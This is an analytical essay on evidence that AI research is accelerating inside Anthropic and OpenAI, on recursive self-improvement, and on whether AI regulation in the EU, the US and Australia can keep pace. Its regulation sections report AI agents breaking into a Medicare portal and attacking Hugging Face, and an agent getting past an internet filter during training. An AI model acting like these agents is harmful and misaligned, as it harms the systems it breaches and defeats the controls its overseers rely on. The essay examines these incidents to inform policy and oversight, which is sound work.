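Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes a broader measure that Anthropic published in September 2026. It uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

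"Leads" is weaker than it sounds, since a person still supplies the prompt and supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. A person or a model had to infer from those records how much a human had contributed, and could easily have missed advice that nobody wrote down.

The share of research work that Claude does also doesn't tell us how much faster research goes. Under the weak-link formula, research would go only 35% faster if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. The actual speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because the tasks it does itself still take time.

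Cunningham and colleagues quote a more dramatic figure from OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The quoted statement gives no starting point, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

### Where AI still needs people

Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up a program that trains a small AI as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, and that real training runs won't speed up by that much. The test also has a fixed goal and an automatic score, unlike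 most research.

In a more open-ended experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result failed to transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Reed predicts this kind of outcome when AI improves against a proxy.

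Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement, which Lambert doubts AI will soon acquire. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, gave various models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared the proposals with what the researcher had done. It rated the best model's proposal above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

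Those percentages overstate how well the models compare with people, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human chose badly. On 127 other occasions, when the human's next move was strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The models' judgement of this kind does seem to be improving, but so far they have done better than people only when the people chose badly, and the judge was a related model.

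OpenAI's figures come from its ordinary research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80% success on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. The futurist Ramez Naam uses these figures in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to argue that an intelligence explosion isn't near.

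These numbers matter because autonomous research means completing many tasks in a row. If a model had an 86% chance of succeeding in each of the 32 quarter-hours of a working day, and a single failure ruined the day's work, it would complete fewer than 1% of days without help. That calculation underestimates agents that notice and correct their own mistakes, but it shows why a model that usually succeeds on short tasks can still need constant supervision.

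Naam contrasts OpenAI's 15 minutes with the several hours that benchmark results would suggest for its newest models, which is 16 to 44 times as long. He acknowledges that the tasks differ. A busy researcher may also step in when the agent would have recovered by itself, which further weakens the comparison. More tellingly, Naam observes that July's results were similar to the average for the whole period. Stepping in too early can't explain this lack of improvement, because staff could have done it all year, but they may have given better models harder work.

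### Twelve times as productive?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that the help was worth as much as having staff who worked about 1.55 times as fast. It suggests that employees who had thought carefully about the question would probably give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

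By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These estimates came from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort.

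Even if every answer were accurate, the company as a whole would speed up less than 12-fold. If half of its work went 12 times as fast and the other half didn't speed up, the company would work only about 1.8 times as fast overall. METR later estimated a similar speedup for Anthropic using other methods.

Companies have nevertheless relied on surveys for important decisions. In early 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low, partly because its model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the models had already reached the top of most relevant tests.

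### Why the time horizon stopped being readable

Many people turned to METR's time horizon for a measure of progress that doesn't depend on what employees say. METR gives models software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by the time skilled people need, that it completes half the time.

According to Anthropic, the horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. That is faster, but it is less clear that the pace has kept rising. In the company's own examples, the horizon was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that, so it grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they don't show continuing acceleration.

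METR found that Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR's existing tasks could measure. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that are too hard for it. For the best models, those tasks now take a skilled person days and are slow and expensive to prepare.

The horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon was only three hours. A company that wanted to let AI do its research unsupervised would care more about this lower figure, and would probably want a success rate well above 80%.

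The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't have the same ceiling, because it combines many tests of different difficulty. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, a doubling every seven months equals about 9 points a year, and a doubling every four months about 15. A further acceleration would mean growth above 15 points a year, and Naam saw no sign of that in September.

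Anthropic's own version of the index includes internal tests, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview. The scores of Anthropic's models had followed a straight line until Mythos Preview, which gained about half a year of normal progress in two months. A single model can score above the trend for many reasons, such as an unusually large training run. In May 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might be starting, but that it was too early to tell.

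### METR looks inside Anthropic

METR soon had much better data. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined Anthropic's figures on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered the estimate very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

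Scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. By that estimate, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace and everything else added about 0.2 times. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, but The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

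METR listed several reasons why the figure could be wrong. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so the models may have improved less at other tasks. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. On the other hand, the future ratio could be higher than METR's estimate if Anthropic automates more of its research.

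Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information, and Infobae reports that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

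METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's incentives are mixed. It was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up, but its chief executive was also calling for the industry to slow down. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which makes METR's investigation more believable than one that repeated the company's marketing.

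The report is the best evidence so far that AI development has sped up inside a leading company, and that AI is a large part of the reason. But it compares only the average pace before October 2025 with the average after, so it can't show that the pace is still rising.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the documentation of Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Anthropic's later document for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR then gave 1.9. These estimates don't measure three successive periods. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. That could mean the newest models are rising above the trend, but all three estimates fall within METR's confidence interval.

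Whether unreleased models are counted also explains part of the disagreement with Naam. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the underlying pace never changed. Anthropic finished training three newer models between July and October, and their scores on its index make that argument much harder to sustain.

### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

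People who argue about whether "recursive self-improvement" has begun often mean different things by it. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill collected these meanings in a note for METR. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk use the term for any feedback from AI to its own improvement. Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Anthropic uses it for AI that builds its successor without human help. Recursive self-improvement has been under way for some time in the broadest sense. It hasn't happened in Anthropic's sense, and nobody has shown that it has happened in Lambert's.

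Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask the narrower question of whether a company's models would still improve at an ever faster pace if its staff and computing power stopped growing. If so, the acceleration is self-sustaining. It needn't last forever, and full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

In their basic model, the strength of the software feedback loop is the product of three quantities:

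return to research × research gain per index point × index points gained from better software

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up by itself.

The return to research is essentially the r of the simple model, and the paper takes it to be about 1, so each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before. The paper uses data on how a model's score rises with its training compute to estimate how software efficiency affects capability. By this estimate, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

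The research gain per point is the hardest quantity to measure. If each point makes researchers about 15% more productive, 4.5 points nearly double their output. This roughly offsets the doubling in difficulty, so the threshold is about 15%.

The paper estimates the actual gain by spreading the fourfold productivity increase that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 beats a model from February 2025, which gives 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of software efficiency makes researchers only about 1.5 times as productive, while the next doubling takes twice as much work. With staff and chips held fixed, each doubling would take over a third longer than the last.

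This is why the authors think the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. They call the calculation rough, and it changes a good deal with the assumed growth of software efficiency. The table applies their formula to three of the estimates they list and keeps their assumption that research effort triples each year:

| Growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
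| 2.5 times a year | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times a year | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times a year | 2.1 | 7% |

If software improves tenfold a year, a gain of 9% per point is enough. But the 9% relies on the survey answer of four, which Cunningham and colleagues themselves think is very likely too high. With Redwood Research's guess of 1.55, the gain is less than 3% per point, which isn't enough in any row of the table. The loop would have to be more than five times as strong to reach the middle threshold. Naam likewise estimates that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

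These calculations are compatible with METR's later finding that progress has doubled in speed. Anthropic's staff and computing power have kept growing, and AI can add a large boost to that growth even if it cannot sustain acceleration alone. A company can also speed up because better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, which produce better models. The paper treats this as a separate loop, slower than the one through software.

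### How each side reads the evidence

In September Naam expected fast progress, including superhuman results in mathematics and parts of programming, but no sudden leap to AI that is superhuman at everything. He thinks such a leap would take a conceptual breakthrough. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November essay, sums up his reasons and those of other participants. Naam argues that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up, and that continued acceleration would require exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, although they accept that progress has accelerated.

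METR's findings undermine Naam's claim that the pace hadn't changed, at least for one company. They don't affect his point about short stretches of research, because METR also found that people still direct most of the work. The rising price of progress affects whether companies can keep paying for it, but it doesn't rule out an accelerating loop.

Patel, a podcaster, thinks AI will soon advance in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went in three years from unreliable addition to solving one of the field's most famous problems. He sees AI research as similar work, in which persistence yields many easy gains that people have missed. This view fits Anthropic's speed test well but fits the design of new training methods less well, because a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a new method may require an expensive training run.

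thezvi goes furthest, writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The word "naive" matters here. METR measured how fast models improve, and nobody knows how to convert that into a date when people become unnecessary. Anthropic's index had reached 26% for work that Claude leads and still stood at zero for work it does alone.

Even so, expectations have shifted. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that the growth of effective compute, which counts both hardware and software, would speed up threefold by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. An approximate doubling at one company by October 2026 makes those numbers look low, though it isn't the same event. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration"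 in its own safety policy.

### Evidence that should change minds

Skeptics should reconsider if the pace rises again in 2027 while staff and computing power grow no faster than before. They would have more reason to do so if the rise appeared on a public index and on messy tasks as well as easily checked ones. A large increase in the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's models complete without help would directly counter Naam's best argument.

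An explosion would look less likely if, a year from now, AI leads most of the research but models are still improving at only about twice the old pace. This would suggest that experiments, computing power or the remaining human decisions had become the limit. If the pace fell back to its level before October 2025, the present acceleration would look like one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and his co-authors describe.

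Companies could provide better evidence without giving away their methods. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish the share of their technical advances that AI produces, and run a randomised trial to measure how much researchers benefit from more capable models. For instance, some teams could use a company's newest model while others kept the previous one. Their easiest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

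Even with good data, a change in pace takes time to detect. After about a year of the faster trend, METR's interval still runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The true figure could rise from 1.9 to 2.5 and stay within that range, so progress could keep accelerating for months before anyone could prove it.

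## Whether ordinary regulation can keep pace

The skeptics' third premise is that ordinary regulation can adapt in time, which depends on how long regulation takes. If AI development has doubled in speed at even one leading company, governments have half as long to respond to each advance.

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has long studied what he calls the pacing problem, in which a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations (*Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Carnegie Council, 2021). His 2011 chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes technology speeding up while legislatures deadlock, agencies stick to old rules and courts take years. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight.

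The term covers four separate delays. A government has to notice a danger, pass a law, bring the law into force and enforce it:

total delay = noticing + passing + bringing into force + enforcing

An agency that already has the necessary powers can skip the middle two. No agency can skip noticing.

### How long AI laws have taken

The moment when a legislature notices a danger is hard to date, so the table starts with the formal proposal of each law.

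| Law | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Months in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 63 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 79 or 87 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

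The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations. A quicker procedure might have produced a law that did not cover the most important kind of AI, so some of the delay was useful.

Companies that make general-purpose models had duties under the EU's AI Act from August 2025, but for a year nobody could penalise them for ignoring them. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

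Passing a law doesn't guarantee that its rules will start on time. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

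American states have been quicker. California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, took a year from introduction to taking effect. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and counting from that bill's introduction, the process took almost two years. For New York's RAISE Act, the period is 22 months, based on the start date of 1 January 2027 given in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Illinois SB 315 provides for audits, but only from 2028.

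Two years is therefore a reasonable round figure for a new American state law, and an optimistic one for the EU.

### What can change in two years

The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, or every seven on the older trend. During any delay it grows by a factor of

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it doubles six times during a two-year delay, growing by a factor of 64. If it doubles every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times, growing by a factor of about 11. So if AI could do one-hour tasks when legislators started work on a law, it could do 64-hour tasks by the time the law took effect on the faster trend, and tasks of about 11 hours on the slower one. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor because twice as many doublings fit into the same delay.

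A system that handles tasks 64 times as long isn't 64 times as dangerous. Suppose that breaking into a particular hospital network would take a skilled person ten hours. The danger to the hospital hardly changes when a system's limit rises from one hour to two, or from 40 to 80, but it might change a great deal when the limit rises from eight to sixteen. Defenders may also have the same models and use them to find the weakness first.

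A system's danger also depends on what it can access. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The breach depended more on an internet connection and a badly protected website than on a long time horizon.

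The factor of 64 is a better guide to how quickly a law's description of AI goes out of date. At that rate, a statute that lists what dangerous systems can do will quickly become outdated. A general duty, such as a duty to take reasonable precautions, will last longer, but companies and courts have to work out what it requires.

### Do current laws reach inside the company?

A law can take effect on time and still miss a fast software feedback loop, because the loop would run on models that a company keeps for itself. Suppose a company automates its research, builds four generations of AI in a year, uses each of the first three only to build the next, and then sells a restricted version of the fourth. A regulator who checks products would see only that version, after the rapid progress had happened.

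Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this weakness to product law, which assumes that companies finish developing a product before deploying it and that risk comes from outside use. They add that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them run code on company servers or launch training runs. The agent that entered the Medicare portal also lacked public models' usual safeguards, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

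Current and proposed laws differ in how far they cover companies' internal use of AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover it explicitly. Kwon and Casper say that both require quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and that developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But the laws apply to models that a company uses "extensively", and neither defines the word. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would be enforced only when a company releases a system to outsiders.

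*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments for and against the view that the EU's AI Act covers internal use, and leaves the question open. The Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider the exemption narrow. Even so, a company that used AI only for AI research, the use that matters most for the feedback loop, could try to rely on it.

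Quarterly summaries would also be too slow for a fast loop. In the simple model with r = 2, where the first doubling takes two months, software doubles once before the first quarterly report and five more times before the second. The first report would be reassuring, and the second would describe software 32 times as efficient. The EU requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the provider decides which changes are material.

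Regulators also have few ways to check what companies report. SB 53 and the RAISE Act call for risk summaries but not the evaluation data behind them, and neither provides for independent verification. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug trials, whose protocols American regulators see before testing starts.

Those comparisons help the skeptics. Nuclear and drug regulators inspect companies under ordinary sector rules long before anything reaches a customer. A legislature could similarly send inspectors into AI laboratories without defining superintelligence. The gaps are in the AI laws that legislatures have passed so far, and ordinary regulation could fill them.

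### Old laws and broad powers

Skeptics can reply that law has always lagged behind technology and societies have usually coped. Marchant recalls discussions around 2006 in which some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no law specific to it. General laws on chemicals and consumer products applied throughout, and no nanotechnology disaster followed. But AI, unlike nanotechnology, could speed up its own development, so the same lag could matter much more.

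A stronger reply is that regulators don't have to wait for new laws. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has broad authority over unfair or deceptive practices that affect consumers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there.

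Australia adopted this approach as national policy in December 2025, when its government dropped proposals for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI and decided to rely on existing privacy, consumer and workplace laws. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that the law professor Niloufer Selvadurai welcomed the decision because it avoided the complications of writing new law for a changing technology. The AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson compared relying on existing laws to regulating drones with road rules. The Medicare breach tested the policy six months later.

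### Five months in Australia

The dates below come mainly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age summarised.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
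| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| The government tells the public and orders a review | 24 September | 97 |
| The government accepts all 18 recommendations of the review | 10 November | 144 |

More than half of the 144 days passed before the government could do anything. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past evaluation and training runs, and then waited another month to report it. Its email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. Jason Kwon agreed at the inquiry that without the email, Australia might never have discovered the breach.

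After that, ordinary institutions moved fairly quickly. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) notes that Parliament had already set up a committee on 20 August to examine whether existing laws were adequate. So the committee could question OpenAI on 6 October, 12 days after the public announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon apologised and supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

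Existing law did less well. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an AI-assisted compilation of other outlets' reports, says the breach broke no current law. It also says the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which is a different explanation. Either way, OpenAI seems unlikely to face a penalty.

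The government has since abandoned its reliance on existing law. It plans a dedicated AI regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It may also make it a crime not to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian, adds that the proposed duties include safety controls at every stage of a model's development, so they could cover internal use.

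Legislation will come in 2027 at the earliest. The case is therefore evidence that technology-neutral law is not enough, but also that ordinary government can adapt. The planned regulator would oversee AI developers in general, and the plan does not depend on a theory of superintelligence.

A 72-hour reporting deadline would have helped only after OpenAI noticed the breach in August. California's existing 15-day rule might not have applied, because it defines reportable incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk.

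### Brussels and Washington

The EU had a law almost ready when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July. At the end of that month, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express quoted a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported their incidents privately before they became public. Australia learned of its breach 83 days late. The prospect of fines from 2 August may have made the companies more forthcoming in Europe, although OpenAI didn't yet know about the Australian breach in July.

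The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was 22 days after its powers began and about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one set of requests covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models on the market. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

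That puts the Commission in a much stronger position than it was in a few months earlier. In May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without obtaining access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. At the time, European officials depended on companies to volunteer access.

By late November, however, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a Future of Life Institute publication. An open letter from three civil society groups urged the EU to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The law itself may be an obstacle. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised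 doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest its reach.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation had been under way for months, according to a New York Post report cited in AP's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026) says it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. This supports the claim about broad powers, since the FTC needed no new law and didn't wait for a scandal. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer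 protection law.

Consumer law doesn't fit these incidents well, though. Hugging Face and the Australian government were victims of an internal system, not customers who had bought a faulty product. Engadget reports that the subpoenas cover marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents about security incidents. The FTC may be able to punish a company that misled the public about its safeguards, but it would be harder to use the same law to dictate how a laboratory isolates an unreleased model. When the agency confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violation.

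### The companies' own pauses

The companies could act faster than any government, but even they were slow to notice. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training,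 evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, Press Trust of India reported that month. It also delayed the launch of its newest model.

Five days is far less time than a legislature would need, and less than the AI Office's 22 days. But OpenAI chose what to stop and will choose when to resume. Its main training run had been running again for just over three weeks when the September incident happened.

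Marchant favours such "soft law", meaning standards and commitments that no court directly enforces, because it can change as fast as the technology. But he and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. He thinks soft law works best when something else backs it up, as when leading journals refuse stem cell papers that don't follow agreed research standards. He also warned that AI companies would have to follow guidelines that hurt their profits. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted costly pauses in 2026, but this was after embarrassing disclosures and while regulators were asking questions, so the pauses aren't good evidence of what companies would do without outside pressure.

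Detecting misbehaviour also takes resources that regulators don't have. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day and using some 7,000 specialised chips to search about 50 petabytes of records for misbehaviour, Information Age reported. At that rate, the A$30 million that Australia gave its AI Safety Institute would last about six weeks. The EU's AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Regulators can't run searches on that scale, so they depend on the companies' reports, perhaps with spot checks by on-site inspectors.

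### Would a special body be quicker?

A separate regime for superintelligence would have to go through the same four stages. Legislators would have to agree on it, and the new body would need to hire staff and write rules before it could enforce anything. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders took the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. That agency took more than three and a half years to create, from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to July 1957, even though the nuclear powers had strong reasons to cooperate and governments already had physical material to count.

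Supporters of a special body can answer that the delay in founding it happens only once, and that the body could then act quickly, as the AI Office did within weeks of getting its powers. But the AI Office oversees general-purpose models of all kinds, and most of the advantage comes from having staff and powers in place beforehand, which an ordinary AI regulator can also have. A body with authority over superintelligence alone would probably have had no jurisdiction over any of the 2026 incidents, because the systems involved did not meet most definitions of it.

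The comparison changes if a fast loop is likely. Australia took 61 days to get from OpenAI's email to an agreed plan, which is quick for a government. In the simple model with r = 2, two months is enough time for software efficiency to double at the start of the loop, and by the fifth month it doubles about every three weeks. No legislature could draft and pass a law that quickly, so any rule meant to restrain such a loop, special or ordinary, would have to be in force before the loop began.

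## The costs of acting too early and of waiting

The skeptics' fourth premise is that adopting a special regime now would do more harm than it prevents. To restrain a fast feedback loop, legislators would have to adopt a rule before anyone knew whether the loop would happen. If it never did, they would have needlessly restricted research and trade.

Much of their argument is against nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A ban on superintelligence is the extreme version, since it allows no one to obtain it.

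### Why powerful AI is hard to contain

Before he joined Meta, Alexandr Wang and two co-authors proposed a strategy for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard the files that contain their models, and technical safeguards would stop the models from helping with attacks. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy and used to sit on OpenAI's board, agrees in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that such attacks could be catastrophic, but she doubts the strategy would work for more than a couple of years.

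Toner's reason is that once somebody has built an AI with a given ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Suppose the first model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus costs $1 billion to train, and software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Six years later, the same ability would cost less than $1.5 million, even if chips got no cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

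She therefore distinguishes fixed-capability targets from frontier targets. A rule about a fixed capability, such as the ability to help make that virus, has to cover more people every year. A rule about the frontier covers only the most advanced systems at any time, and training those takes a huge computing cluster. Toner says her argument doesn't apply to frontier targets. The first superintelligence would presumably be a frontier system, so a government might be able to prevent it by monitoring a few large clusters. But the cost of building one would keep falling, so a permanent ban would slowly become a rule about a fixed capability.

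Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation would do harm even if it succeeded. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say it would reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models. An attacker who found a flaw in one model could then exploit it in every product that used that model, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside a few companies would have the access they need to study the safety of the most advanced models. And if somebody leaked a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, nonproliferation would fail suddenly, and a society that had relied on it would be unprepared.

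A few companies already dominate advanced AI, so only the concentration that the regime adds counts against it. That increase could still be large if licences kept new competitors out.

### What resilience offers

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience. Some of their proposals strengthen society generally, for example by protecting the free press and labour markets. Others would give governments more technical expertise or pay for early warning systems and defences against specific threats. They call these "no regret" policies because they help however AI develops. They don't apply the label to promoting open models and competition, which could make a superintelligence harder to control.

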